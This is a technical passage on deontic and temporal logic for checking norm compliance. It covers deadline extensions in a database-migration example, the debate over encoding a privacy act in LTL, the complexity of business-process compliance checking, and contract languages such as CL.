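- start at t, and extend by x at u ⇒ OBL done from t + 61 to t + 61 + x
- start at t, and extend by x at u ⤳ no violation at t + 61
- start at t, extend by x at u, and OBL done at t + 61 + x ⇒ violation at t + 61 + x

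If the agent starts at 14:00 and the engineer grants 30 more minutes at 14:40, the new deadline is 15:30. The defeater blocks the violation that clause 2 would otherwise produce at 15:01. The ten-minute rollback period also moves, because the rollback depends on a violation. A second extension would need rules that count from the current deadline instead of the start.

Waiving the report is less simple, because "done" means sending a report on a finished migration. A defeater against the duty to be "done" would release the agent from the migration as well. The waiver therefore has to replace one duty with another, again provided that u is no later than t + 60:

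- OBL done at u, and waive report at u ⤳ no OBL done from u + 1
- start at t, OBL done at u, and waive report at u ⇒ OBL finished from u + 1 to t + 61

The new duty needs its own rules for discharge and violation, and its violation must also lead to the rollback.

Suppose the agent is still copying tables at 15:00, and the engineer grants 30 more minutes at 15:01. The rules above ignore this extension, so the agent would have to undo a migration that the engineer wants it to finish. Replacing the time limit with a condition that the duty is still in force would not be a good solution, because an extension at 15:01 would count and one at 15:02 would not. The rules for clause 2 keep the duty in force until 15:01 so that the program can test for a violation.

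Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo (2017), in *Changes to Temporary Norms*, consider norms with an expiry date. One example is an Italian region's call for project proposals, which is extended because it attracted too few applications. They distinguish extensions by whether the norm's effects are preserved in the period that the change creates. In the company's case, that period is the minute between 15:00 and 15:01, and the company has to decide what happens to the breach and to the duty to roll back.

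If the extension cancels the breach, the deadline counts as having been 15:30 all along. The duty to roll back disappears with the violation that triggered it, and an agent that reports at 15:20 is fully compliant. However, no violation is final while the engineer can still grant an extension, and if a company often grants extensions late, its records would show late migrations as punctual. An agent that had already restored the old database before the extension would also have undone its work because of a breach that no longer exists.

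If the extension cancels only the rollback, the breach remains on record but has lost its reparation. An agent that reports at 15:20, with the engineer's agreement, would then get the same grade as one that abandons the database half-migrated. The company can avoid this by making the new deadline a replacement reparation:

- start ⇒ O done ⊗ O done-by-15:30

The agent that reports at 15:20 now has a weakly compliant run, with one breach and one repair. This seems the best default, since the agent was late and the customers had to wait. It also fits the wording of clause 5, because at 15:01 there is no longer a running deadline to extend. If the company wants late extensions to cancel breaches, it should add this to the clause, with a time limit for granting them.

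A late waiver of the report may deserve different treatment. Suppose the agent finishes the migration at 14:48 but never sends the report. From 15:01, clause 3 requires it to roll back a migration that worked, so a waiver granted then must at least cancel the rollback. If the report was only for the engineer's benefit, the engineer should probably be able to cancel the breach as well.

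## Can temporal logic express the same norms?

Engineers have powerful tools for checking hardware and software against temporal logic formulas, so many researchers on business processes and software agents have written norms as temporal formulas instead of defeasible rules. Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* uses the fictional privacy act from the earlier sections to argue that this can give the wrong legal result. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) makes a similar case about business processes. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) replies that the fault lies in Governatori's formulas, not in the logic.

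### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run as a sequence of states. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first state. LTL adds these operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if":

- X p: p holds at the next step
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually")
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always")
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that ("until")
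- p W q: the same as p U q, except that q may never hold, in which case p always holds ("weak until")

The original version of LTL describes runs that never end. Because business processes end, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for finite traces. In one of its examples, a customer who pays for a booking must eventually get the ticket, written as G(pay → F ticket).

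"Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) are duals, since F p means the same as ¬G ¬p. Permission and obligation are also duals in the usual scheme, where P p = ¬O ¬p. Governatori's argument depends on this similarity.

### The privacy act as LTL formulas

Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. The act classifies situations as follows:

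| Court order? | What the organisation does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anything | Compliant |
| No | Collects neither kind of information | Compliant |
| No | Collects only personal information, then destroys it | Weakly compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and does not destroy it | Not compliant |
| No | Collects medical information | Not compliant |

Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, about the act. They all agreed that an organisation without a court order breaks the law by collecting medical information, even if it destroys the personal information collected alongside it. Alechina and colleagues accept this classification, so the dispute is only about whether LTL can reproduce it.

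The argument has three premises:

1. A standing prohibition applies at every moment, so "A is forbidden" becomes G ¬A.
2. A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which is F A.
3. A run complies with the act if it satisfies all the formulas.

A direct translation does not work, because a court order would make both G ¬A and F A true, a contradiction. LTL has no way for one rule to defeat another, so Governatori adds "no court order" to the conditions of the ban. The rule about destruction causes a different problem. It applies after a violation, but the obvious formula for one, G ¬A ∧ A, can never be true, because G ¬A implies that A is false now. Governatori therefore defines a temporal version of ⊗. A run satisfies φ ⊗ ψ if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later.

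The act then becomes four formulas:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

N1 contains the ban on collecting personal information and the reparation for violating it. N2 is meant to permit the collection under a court order. N3 and N4 are meant to make the rule on medical information follow the rule on personal information.

Suppose an organisation never has a court order. It collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. This run satisfies all four formulas:

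- N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection.
- N2 is true because there is no court order.
- N3 is true because A happens, so its condition, G ¬A, is false.
- N4 is true because A and D both happen.

The formulas therefore classify the run as compliant, although the organisation collected medical information unlawfully.

### The reply

Alechina and colleagues reject the second premise. F A means the organisation *will* collect personal information, whereas a permission leaves open whether it does. So N4 means that an organisation that collects personal information will also collect medical information. N3 has the opposite fault, because its ban on collecting medical information ends as soon as the organisation collects personal information, even illegally.

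The formulas also reject runs that the act allows. An organisation that has a court order but decides not to collect anything fails N2. An organisation that illegally collects personal information, destroys it and never touches medical information should be weakly compliant, but it fails N4. Governatori notices that the formulas make F A and F D equivalent, and calls this harmless for the purpose of the paper, but a compliance checker that used them would report a breach whenever an organisation collected one kind of information without the other.

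In place of N1 to N4, Alechina and colleagues write one formula for each grade of compliance:

- fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

A run is fully compliant if, at every step, the organisation either has a court order or collects nothing. It is weakly compliant if the organisation collects personal information illegally at least once, destroys it after every such collection, and never collects medical information without an order. It is violating if, at some step without an order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The run that caused the paradox satisfies the third, because D happens at step 1 without an order.

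None of these formulas represents a permission. The court order appears only as a condition under which collecting information is not a violation.

Alechina and colleagues point out that the formulas still differ from the act in one way. The act excuses an organisation only if it destroys the information before accessing it, but an organisation that reads the information for a year and then destroys it still satisfies F B. They suggest replacing B with "not read until destroyed", or ¬read U destroyed.

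### Whether any formula can mean "obligatory"

The three formulas sort runs correctly, but they do not show that LTL can express the concept of obligation. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two tasks and prove that LTL cannot do the second. Their proof assumes that LTL has an operator for "p is obligatory when q", and that a run satisfies a formula built with it exactly when the run complies with the norm. It then derives a contradiction:

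1. Take a run that complies with the obligation. It satisfies the formula.
2. The negation of the formula should mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so the run complies with it too.
4. The run therefore satisfies both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

The proof uses no properties of time, so it would apply equally to any logic with ordinary negation in which satisfying a formula was supposed to mean complying with a norm. Governatori notes that the privacy act paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. Both results count against treating obligation and permission as a pair of operators over the same runs, but neither shows a weakness specific to "always" and "eventually".

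LTL doesn't need an obligation operator to decide whether a run complies. Neufeld and colleagues use the term "compliance specification" for a formula that is true of exactly the compliant runs. For an obligation to do p whenever q holds, the specification is G(q → p). Alechina and colleagues have the better case on this question of expressive power. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) hold that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, but they still use LTL to describe violations.

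LTL cannot express some rules about runs, such as the rule that a warehouse must inspect every second delivery. It cannot track whether the number of deliveries so far is odd or even, so the log would have to mark every second delivery. De Giacomo and colleagues use a stronger logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions (patterns that can repeat) and can express such a rule directly.

### Who does the legal reasoning

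Governatori concedes that his paper shows only that one encoding fails. Someone could still list all the runs that do not breach the norms and write formulas to fit them. Governatori considers this useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply at each point and which runs violate them, which is the job the logic was supposed to do. Also, if they derived the formulas from a system's own lawful runs, checking the system against them would always succeed.

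The second reason does not apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, which come from the text of the act and which an organisation's run can violate. The first reason is harder to answer. Someone had to work out that a court order removes both bans and that destroying the personal information removes neither. The formulas record these conclusions but do not explain why medical information depends on a court order about personal information.

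Suppose the legislature amends the law so that organisations may also collect personal information with the person's written consent, E. With defeasible rules, the drafter adds a rule that consent permits A and makes it stronger than the ban on A. The existing rule that a permission for A implies a permission for D then covers medical information too. In the LTL version, the drafter has to replace all six occurrences of C across the three formulas with (C ∨ E). This is tedious but not difficult, and a drafter who had defined "authorised" as an abbreviation for C would need to change only the definition.

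A second amendment causes more trouble. Suppose organisations may also collect medical information in an emergency, M, but get no new right to collect personal information. The two bans no longer have the same exceptions, so a single abbreviation is not enough. The formula for full compliance becomes:

- G((C ∨ E ∨ ¬A) ∧ (C ∨ E ∨ M ∨ ¬D))

The other two formulas need similar changes. With defeasible rules, the drafter adds one more permission and one more priority. If the legislature then makes consent invalid for children unless a parent has signed, the LTL drafter has to work out the combined effect of all these exceptions by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warns that such manual translation invites human error. Governatori's objection is therefore a good point about ease of writing, particularly for laws that change often.

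Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni automate the translation with a program that goes through every combination of truth values for the basic statements, 16 for A, B, C and D. For each combination, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives the obligations that apply. If the prover derives an obligation to do p but cannot prove p, the program marks the combination as a violating state. The resulting LTL formula requires runs to avoid all such states. Thirty statements would give more than a billion combinations, but the program needs to do the calculation only once, unless an amendment requires the drafter to change the defeasible rules and run it again. The program removes the manual work of translation, but the legal reasoning still takes place in a deontic logic.

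Obligations that arise from a breach are also hard to translate. Neufeld and colleagues show that a formula requiring full compliance makes the secondary duty redundant, because a run that satisfies the formula never triggers that duty. A formula requiring only weak compliance usually makes the primary duty redundant instead. For example, a formula for weak compliance with "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently" would allow any number of gentle killings.

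One example is a game in which a merchant collects goods and takes them to market. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but a merchant who enters one must hand over the goods to bandits. Under the formula for full compliance, the merchant cannot leave home, because every route out passes through a dangerous area. Under the formula for weak compliance, the best route passes through two dangerous areas, even though the second could be avoided. A program that reasoned with the defeasible rules during the game avoided the second area.

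Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, solve this problem by giving each norm its own LTL violation formula and a penalty. The penalties provide the ranking that a single formula lacks. In their version of the game, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods during an attack. After training, the merchant entered the unavoidable first area, handed over the goods and avoided the second area.

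In a later talk, Governatori still argued that temporal logic either misses aspects of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the law. The first half is easier to defend, because an LTL formula can give the right verdict on a run without identifying which norm prevailed or what the organisation must now do.

### Two breaches and one repair

Suppose an organisation illegally collects personal information on Monday and again on Tuesday, then destroys some on Wednesday. It never has a court order or collects medical information. Governatori's N1 is true of this run, because ⊗ requires only that some breach is repaired at the same step or later. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues classify the run as weakly compliant, because each collection is followed by a destruction, even though it is the same destruction for both.

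This verdict is correct if the organisation destroyed everything it had collected. If it destroyed only Monday's information, it has not repaired Tuesday's breach, and neither encoding detects this.

The encodings can differ if the second breach comes after the repair. Suppose the organisation collects on Monday, destroys on Tuesday and collects again on Wednesday. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues classify this run as violating, because no destruction follows Wednesday's collection. N1 is true at the start of the run, since Monday's breach has a repair. But Governatori checks the formulas at every state of the paradoxical run, and if N1 must also be true on Wednesday, this run violates N1 as well. A drafter who uses ⊗ therefore has to specify at which states the formula must be true.

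No LTL formula can require at least as many repairs as breaches in a way that works for runs of every length. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to translate a formula on finite traces into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A machine with ten states, for example, cannot distinguish eleven different numbers of unrepaired breaches. Even a correct count would not solve the problem, because the organisation could destroy Monday's information in two batches and keep Tuesday's.

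A better solution is to label each collection and write a separate formula for each label:

- G(¬C ∧ A₁ → F B₁)
- G(¬C ∧ A₂ → F B₂)

Here B₁ means destroying the information from collection 1. Akinkunmi and Babalola do essentially the same thing when they tie each obligation to the situation that triggered it. Defeasible rules need the labels too, because if a ⊗ chain refers only to "destroy", a single destruction can satisfy every duty to destroy in force at that step. A rule with a variable for the collection makes the labels easier to write.

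*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an earlier system of this general type that did not allow several violations of the same norm. LDLf has a related difficulty with repeated violations. It lets a formula refer to the status of another constraint, so a drafter can avoid the impossible condition G ¬A ∧ A by making a duty begin when a ban becomes permanently violated. But once "never collect personal information" is permanently violated, a second collection does not change its status.

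Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan handle repeated violations in their program rather than in the formulas. Once the merchant enters one dangerous area, a violation formula such as F danger remains true for the rest of the run, so the program resets the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because the penalty would have been the same either way.

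### Putting a time limit on the repair

The formula F B sets no deadline, so a monitor can never report a violation of it while the run continues.

If the deadline is an event, LTL is sufficient. With q for the trigger, p for the required act or condition and d for the deadline, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe violations as:

- achievement obligation: F(q ∧ (¬p U d))
- maintenance obligation: F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p))

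In the first formula, the deadline arrives before the party has done p. In the second, p fails before the deadline has passed. An act at the same step as the deadline is too late under the first formula, but on time under a different formula that Alechina, Logan and Dastani give in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). Their formula uses operators for the past, so a monitor can evaluate it at once from what has already happened. In both versions, an achievement obligation is not violated if the deadline event never occurs, as with the cancelled wedding.

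A limit of 30 days requires a clock, because repeating the operator X only counts steps. Metric temporal logic gives each state a timestamp and each operator an interval. F[0,30] p is true if p holds at some step between 0 and 30 time units from now, and G[0,30] p is true if p holds at every step in that period. With time in days, the rule about destruction becomes:

- G(¬C ∧ A → F[0,30] B)

The time limit also distinguishes between two breaches in some cases where only one repair follows. If the organisation collects information on days 0 and 20 and destroys all of it on day 45, the destruction is in time for the second collection but 15 days late for the first. But destroying any of the information on day 25 satisfies the formula for both collections, so the drafter still needs the labels.

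Clauses 2 and 3 of the database example fit the same pattern. With time in minutes, and with "done" and "restored" as in the ⊗ chain, the three grades are:

- fully compliant: G(start → F[0,60] done)
- weakly compliant: F(start ∧ ¬F[0,60] done) ∧ G(start ∧ ¬F[0,60] done → F(60,70] restored)
- violating: F(start ∧ ¬F[0,60] done ∧ ¬F(60,70] restored)

The round bracket excludes minute 60. Under both the formulas and the chain, if an agent starts at 14:00, a rollback at 15:07 counts as a repair but one at 14:25 does not.

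Clause 5 is more awkward, because it lets the engineer extend the deadline by any number of minutes. The intervals in metric temporal logic are fixed numbers, so an extension of 30 minutes needs its own formula:

- G(start ∧ F[0,60] extend-by-30 → F[0,90] done)

The original formula then needs a condition that excludes extended runs, and the rollback interval must move from (60,70] to (90,100]. An extension of 20 minutes needs another set of formulas. The company could limit the engineer to a few standard extensions, or write a program that generates the formulas when the engineer grants an extension. The defeasible rules for clause 5 use a variable x for the extension's length, so the drafter writes them only once.

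## How a process is checked, and how hard that is

A program that checks a process model has to compare the rules with every trace the model allows. Each comparison is quick. The difficulty comes from the number of traces, which can exceed ten billion for a model with fewer than a hundred tasks.

### Tasks, blocks and effects

Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, build process models from single tasks and three kinds of block:

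- SEQ(X, Y): the process carries out X and then Y.
- XOR(X, Y): the process carries out either X or Y, but not both.
- AND(X, Y): the process carries out X and Y in parallel, so their tasks can mix in any order that respects the order within each.

Blocks can contain other blocks but cannot partly overlap, and the model cannot contain loops. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues call such models "structured". Many models of real processes meet these restrictions, including 406 of the 604 in a collection from the software company SAP.

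Each task has a set of effects, which are statements that hold once the task is complete. The program computes the state after a task by removing anything from the previous state that the task's effects contradict, then adding those effects. A statement therefore stays true until a later task contradicts it.

The usual example in the PCL literature is a bank's process for opening accounts, which has to comply with rules against money laundering. In a simplified version, the tasks are:

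| Task | Effect |
|---|---|
| A: enter a new customer's details | new |
| B: check the customer's identity | checked |
| C: record the check | recorded |
| D: open the account | account |
| E: accept a deposit | positive |
| F: accept an empty balance | ¬positive |
| G: activate the account | active |
| H: notify the customer | notified |

The model is SEQ(A, B, C, D, XOR(E, F), G, H), which has two traces, one with a deposit and one without. The rules are:

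- r1: new ⇒ O checked (achievement, with the opening of the account as the deadline)
- r2: checked ⇒ O recorded (achievement, by the end of the process)
- r3: active ⇒ O positive ⊗ O approved (maintenance for the balance, then achievement for the manager's approval, both until the end of the process)

The money-laundering rules are r1 and r2. Rule r3 is the positive-balance rule from the section on exceptions, without the exemption for VIP accounts.

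### The checking procedure

Governatori and Rotolo, in *A conceptually rich model of business process compliance*, developed a language for chains of reparation in business processes, together with a procedure for checking a trace against them. In outline, the program goes through the trace one task at a time and does the following:

1. It updates the state with the task's effects.
2. It compares the state with each obligation in force and, by the rule for that kind of obligation, discharges it, reports a violation or carries it forward.
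3. If the party has violated an obligation in a ⊗ chain, it brings the next link into force.
4. It applies the rules to the new state to find out which obligations the task has triggered. They apply from the next task onwards.

Step 4 uses the proof procedure for defeasible rules, which takes linear time. For the trace with a deposit, the program gets these results:

| Task | New effect | What happens to the obligations |
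|---|---|---|
| A | new | r1 requires an identity check |
| B | checked | the bank discharges r1, and r2 requires a record |
| C | recorded | the bank discharges r2 |
| D | account | no change |
| E | positive | no change |
| G | active | r3 requires a positive balance |
| H | notified | the balance is positive, so the program carries r3 forward |
| end | none | r3 ends without a violation |

The trace with an empty balance is the same up to task D. Task F then adds ¬positive, and task G brings r3 into force. At task H the balance is still not positive, so the bank has violated the first link of r3 and now needs a manager's approval, which no task provides. The deadline for approval is the end of the process, when the bank violates the second link too and the trace becomes non-compliant. If the bank added a task for the manager's approval after H, the trace would be weakly compliant.

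As with the backup in the database example, the trigger must not come too early. If r3 applied as soon as the account was opened, any task between then and the deposit would cause a violation.

In the abstract framework of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, a primary obligation applies from the state after its trigger, but a reparation already applies in the state where the violation occurs. A single task can therefore violate an obligation and perform the reparation at the same time, as in the gentle murder.

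Their framework also assumes that every deadline arrives when the process ends. This gives each obligation a definite verdict, but duties that outlast the process are checked only up to its end. For example, a bank may open an account in a day but have to keep the record of the customer's identity check for years. Checking the account-opening process can show that the bank made the record, but not that it kept the record for as long as required.

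### One live chain per task and rule

To follow a reparation chain, the program has to keep track of which breach each link belongs to. PCL identifies a chain by the task that triggered it and the rule that produced it, and assumes that only one chain for each combination of task and rule is active at a time.

This is usually safe in a model without loops, where each task occurs at most once in a trace. But if a customer can open several accounts in one visit, the bank repeats tasks D to G. When the customer opens two accounts with empty balances, task G and rule r3 produce both chains. The program cannot tell them apart, so a manager's approval of one account appears to repair both breaches. The same problem arises if a single task activates two accounts at once. The drafter can avoid it by including the account number in the rule and the effects, much as separate labels distinguished the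 collections of personal information in the privacy act.

The abstract framework has a similar limitation, because a second trigger has no effect while the obligation is in force. In *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, the periods when an obligation is in force can overlap, but one event can satisfy the requirement in all of them.

### Full and partial compliance

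A process model is fully compliant if every possible trace complies with the rules, partially compliant if at least one does, and non-compliant if none does. Full compliance implies partial compliance, since every model has at least one trace.

The account-opening process is partially compliant, because the trace with a deposit complies and the trace with an empty balance does not. Suppose the bank wants to save time by opening the account while staff check the customer's identity. The model becomes SEQ(A, AND(SEQ(B, C), D), XOR(E, F), G, H), which has six traces:

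| Order of the parallel tasks | With a deposit | With an empty balance |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | compliant | violates r3 |
| B, D, C | compliant | violates r3 |
| D, B, C | violates r1 | violates r1 and r3 |

The new model is still partially compliant, but it now allows the bank to open an account before checking the customer's identity. To make it fully compliant, the bank has to move the identity check back before the account opening and remove task F. If weak compliance is enough, it can keep task F and add the manager's approval.

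Partial compliance means only that staff can comply if they choose the right path, so it is a weak result for an organisation that wants to prevent breaches. It is more useful as a test of whether the process is worth repairing. If a model is non-compliant, removing paths cannot help, and the organisation has to change the tasks or their order.

For a rule with reparations, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues apply the definitions of full and partial compliance twice, once to the primary obligation and once to the whole chain. If the bank adds the manager's approval after every empty balance, some traces meet the duty to keep a positive balance and the others repair the breach. The model is then partially compliant with the primary obligation and fully compliant with the chain.

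A model is fully compliant with a set of rules exactly when it is fully compliant with each rule, so a program can check the rules one at a time. This does not work for partial compliance. Suppose a process can either check the customer's identity and accept an empty balance, or skip the check and accept a deposit. One trace complies with r1 and another complies with r3, but no trace complies with both.

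### How traces multiply

Each choice in a sequence multiplies the number of traces by the number of options. Two choices with two options each give 2 × 2 = 4 traces, and ten such choices give 1,024.

Parallel branches multiply traces faster. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*, give the example of three parallel branches with two tasks each. Six tasks have 6! = 720 possible orders, but each branch fixes the order of its own two tasks, which halves the number once for each branch:

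- 6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 traces

Adding one task to each branch gives:

- 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 traces

So three more tasks produce almost 19 times as many traces. A process with two such blocks in sequence has 1,680 × 1,680 traces, or about 2.8 million.

Real models can allow many more traces. The SAP models in the 2019 paper have about 16 tasks on average and at most 86, but one of them allows 1.76 × 10¹⁰ traces. A checker that handled a thousand traces a second would take more than six months to check them all. A model with loops has infinitely many traces unless the designer limits the repetitions, so most of this work excludes loops.

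### Why the general problem is hard

In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen proved that deciding whether a structured model is partially compliant is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is fully compliant is coNP-complete. These results are stronger evidence of difficulty than a large number of traces, since a clever program might not need to examine every trace.

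A problem is in NP if a program can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right evidence, which here is a compliant trace. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input size. A problem is in coNP if a program can quickly confirm a "no" answer given the right evidence, which here is a trace that violates a rule.

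The proof for partial compliance uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once using only the one-way roads shown. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turn any such map into a process:

1. Each town becomes a task, and all of these tasks run in parallel. Each trace therefore visits all the towns once, in some order.
2. Wherever there is no road from one town to another, a punctual obligation forbids the second town's task immediately after the first town's.
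3. A dummy task at the end satisfies whatever obligations the last town triggers.

Suppose there are three towns, X, Y and Z, with roads only from X to Y and from Y to Z. The process has six traces and four obligations, and only the trace X, Y, Z complies. A fast method for checking partial compliance would therefore also quickly find routes that visit every town once. The process in this proof has no choices and every rule is simple, so parallel tasks and a large enough set of rules are enough to make partial compliance hard to check.

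The proof that full compliance is hard to check uses only one obligation, but its requirement can be a complex formula. The proof starts with any formula built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". For each basic statement, the process has a choice between a task that makes it true and one that makes it false. A final task then triggers an obligation to make the whole formula true. The traces cover every combination of truth values, so the process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

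The choices in this proof run in parallel, but they could also run one after another, because their order does not affect the final state. Removing parallel tasks from a model would therefore not make full compliance easy to check if the rules can contain complex formulas.

Both proofs leave out reparations. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* extends the results to sets of conditional obligations with reparations and finds the same complexity classes. It also finds that the process model and the rules are each tractable on their own, and that the difficulty comes from combining them.

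Checking a process is still hard with temporal logic. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues point out that checking a model against LTL formulas is in general PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP.

Other checkers save time by approximating. One method works through the parallel branches separately and, after a choice, keeps only the effects that all the options share. In the account-opening process, it would have no record of the balance after the choice between E and F. It would also miss the breach in which the bank opens the account before the identity check, because that depends on the order in which tasks from different branches run.

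### Cases that stay tractable

The main way to make full compliance tractable is to restrict each trigger, requirement and deadline to a literal, which is a single statement or its negation. For structured models and several conditional obligations without reparations, the results are:

| Question | Literals only | Any formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Does at least one trace comply? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
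| Does every trace comply? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does no trace comply? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The restriction makes full compliance easier to check because the program can look for a violation of one rule at a time. With literals, it can also describe the violation by the order of a few tasks. For r1 in the parallel version of the account-opening process, it only has to check whether D can come after A but before B. The model allows this, so the program can conclude that the process is not fully compliant without generating the six traces. If the trigger were a formula such as "the account is active and the customer lives abroad", the answer could depend on several tasks and on whether another task had since reversed one of their effects.

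Partial compliance stays hard because a single trace has to satisfy all the rules at once.

The method in the 2019 paper by Colombo Tosatto and colleagues splits a model into versions without choices, then looks for task orders that would violate a rule. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of choices, but the method does not have to list the orders in which parallel tasks can run. In tests on artificial models, it checked a process with about 10¹⁰⁷ traces in 132 milliseconds. Regorous, a checker that goes through every trace, took 23 seconds for a model with 252 traces and 47 seconds for one with 63,504. It did not finish any of the other eight models within ten minutes.

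The algorithm printed in the paper appears to be flawed. It rejects a possible violation if the required task *can* occur in time, when it should do so only if the task *must* occur in time. In the parallel version of the account-opening process, B can come before D, so the printed algorithm would report no violation of r1, even though D can also come first. The program used in the tests may differ from the printed version, but the test times are better evidence of how much work the approach can save than of its accuracy.

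*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* replaces this method with one that runs in polynomial time. The new method represents the model as a tree, with tasks as leaves and blocks as branching points. It works out what each task contributes to a possible violation, then combines the results block by block until it reaches the root. It doesn't need to split the model into a separate version for each choice.

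Many rules do not fit this method. Rule r3 has a reparation, so the method could check only the rule's first link and would treat an approved empty balance as a plain breach. Exceptions are also a problem, because a rule that applies "unless the account is VIP" has more than one literal in its conditions. A drafter could sometimes add a new statement that stands for the combination, but would then have to work out which tasks make it true.

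*Proving Regulatory Compliance* identifies another tractable case, with a single conditional obligation, no parallel branches and limits on how effects can change. Adding either more obligations or a reparation makes the problem intractable again. Its author accepts that this case may not be expressive enough to be useful.

### Checking one recorded trace

A recorded trace has a fixed order of tasks and no choices left to make, so the program only has to go through it once. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show that the time this takes is at most proportional to the product of the number of tasks, the number of obligations and the time needed to test one formula. A log with 100 steps and 20 obligations needs about 2,000 tests. Complex formulas make each test slower but do not create more traces. Loops are not a problem either, because a finished log is finite even when tasks repeat.

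The hardness proofs depend on a program being able to check a trace quickly. Without that, a compliant trace would not be good evidence of partial compliance, and a violating trace would not be good evidence against full compliance.

In the database example, if the agent copies ten tables in parallel, a model of its task allows 10! = 3,628,800 orders for the copying alone, while the log of a finished run contains only one. None of the five clauses depends on the order of copying.

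A check of one log, however, covers only the runs in that log, and a check of the model covers only runs that follow the model. The 2019 paper distinguishes compliance from conformance, which means that a run matches the process model. A run can follow the model and still break a rule, as when a clerk at the bank accepts an empty balance without approval. It can also depart from the model without breaking any rule, for example if the clerk checks the customer's identity twice.

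## Contract languages with parties, powers and remedies

The rules for the bank's process all bind the bank, so a checker does not need to record who owes what to whom. A contract binds at least two parties, and each wants to know what the others owe. An obligation in a contract language therefore names the party that owes it, the debtor, and often the party that can claim it, the creditor. An obligation that names both is a directed obligation. Many contract languages also include powers, which let a party change what someone owes, for example by waiving a debt or ending the contract. A few also determine who is to blame if performance fails.

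In *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes*, Daskalopulu uses the example of Susan, who agrees to deliver a pizza to Peter. Under contract law, Peter can claim damages if she does not deliver it. If her promise is a condition of the contract, he can also end the contract, so he no longer owes the price. If it is only a warranty, he still has to pay.

The obvious formula makes damages due as soon as Susan fails to deliver. Daskalopulu considers it more accurate to give Peter a power:

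- O_s deliver → [not s: deliver] Pow_p O_s damages

The letters s and p stand for Susan and Peter. The formula means that if Susan has to deliver and does not, Peter has the power to create an obligation for her to pay damages. She owes no damages until he uses that power. In a ⊗ chain, by contrast, the next obligation comes into force automatically. This works well for interest on a late invoice, but not for a remedy that the injured party may decide not to claim.

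Contract languages are easier to compare if they all express the same clause. Suppose a creditor sends an invoice for €100 on 1 March. The debtor must pay within 14 days or, failing that, pay €105 within 7 more days.

### CL: obligations over actions

Prisacariu and Schneider (2011), in *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts*, present CL, a logic in which obligations apply to actions instead of states of affairs. Actions can be basic, such as "pay", or combined: a + b is a choice between a and b, a · b is a followed by b, and a × b is both at the same time. With C for any contract clause, the main expressions are:

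- O_C(a): a is obligatory, and C applies if the party does not do a
- F_C(a): a is forbidden, and C applies if the party does a
- P(a): a is permitted
- [b] C: C applies after b

An obligation without a reparation is written O(a), and a party that violates it violates the whole contract. The reparation C can itself contain obligations with reparations, so CL can express the same nesting as a ⊗ chain. CL can also express a duty to pay in either euros or dollars as a single obligation, whereas the links of a ⊗ chain cannot contain "or".

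The semantics uses a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for one or more simultaneous actions. In outline, O_C(pay) is true in a state if:

- an arrow for paying leaves that state
- every state at the end of such an arrow carries a mark for "payment was obligatory"
- the states that the party reaches by other arrows do not carry such marks
- C is true in every state that the party reaches by not paying

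C applies only in the state after the breach. This avoids the contradiction in Forrester's gentle murder example, but CL cannot express that example as worded, because both duties in the example apply at the same time.

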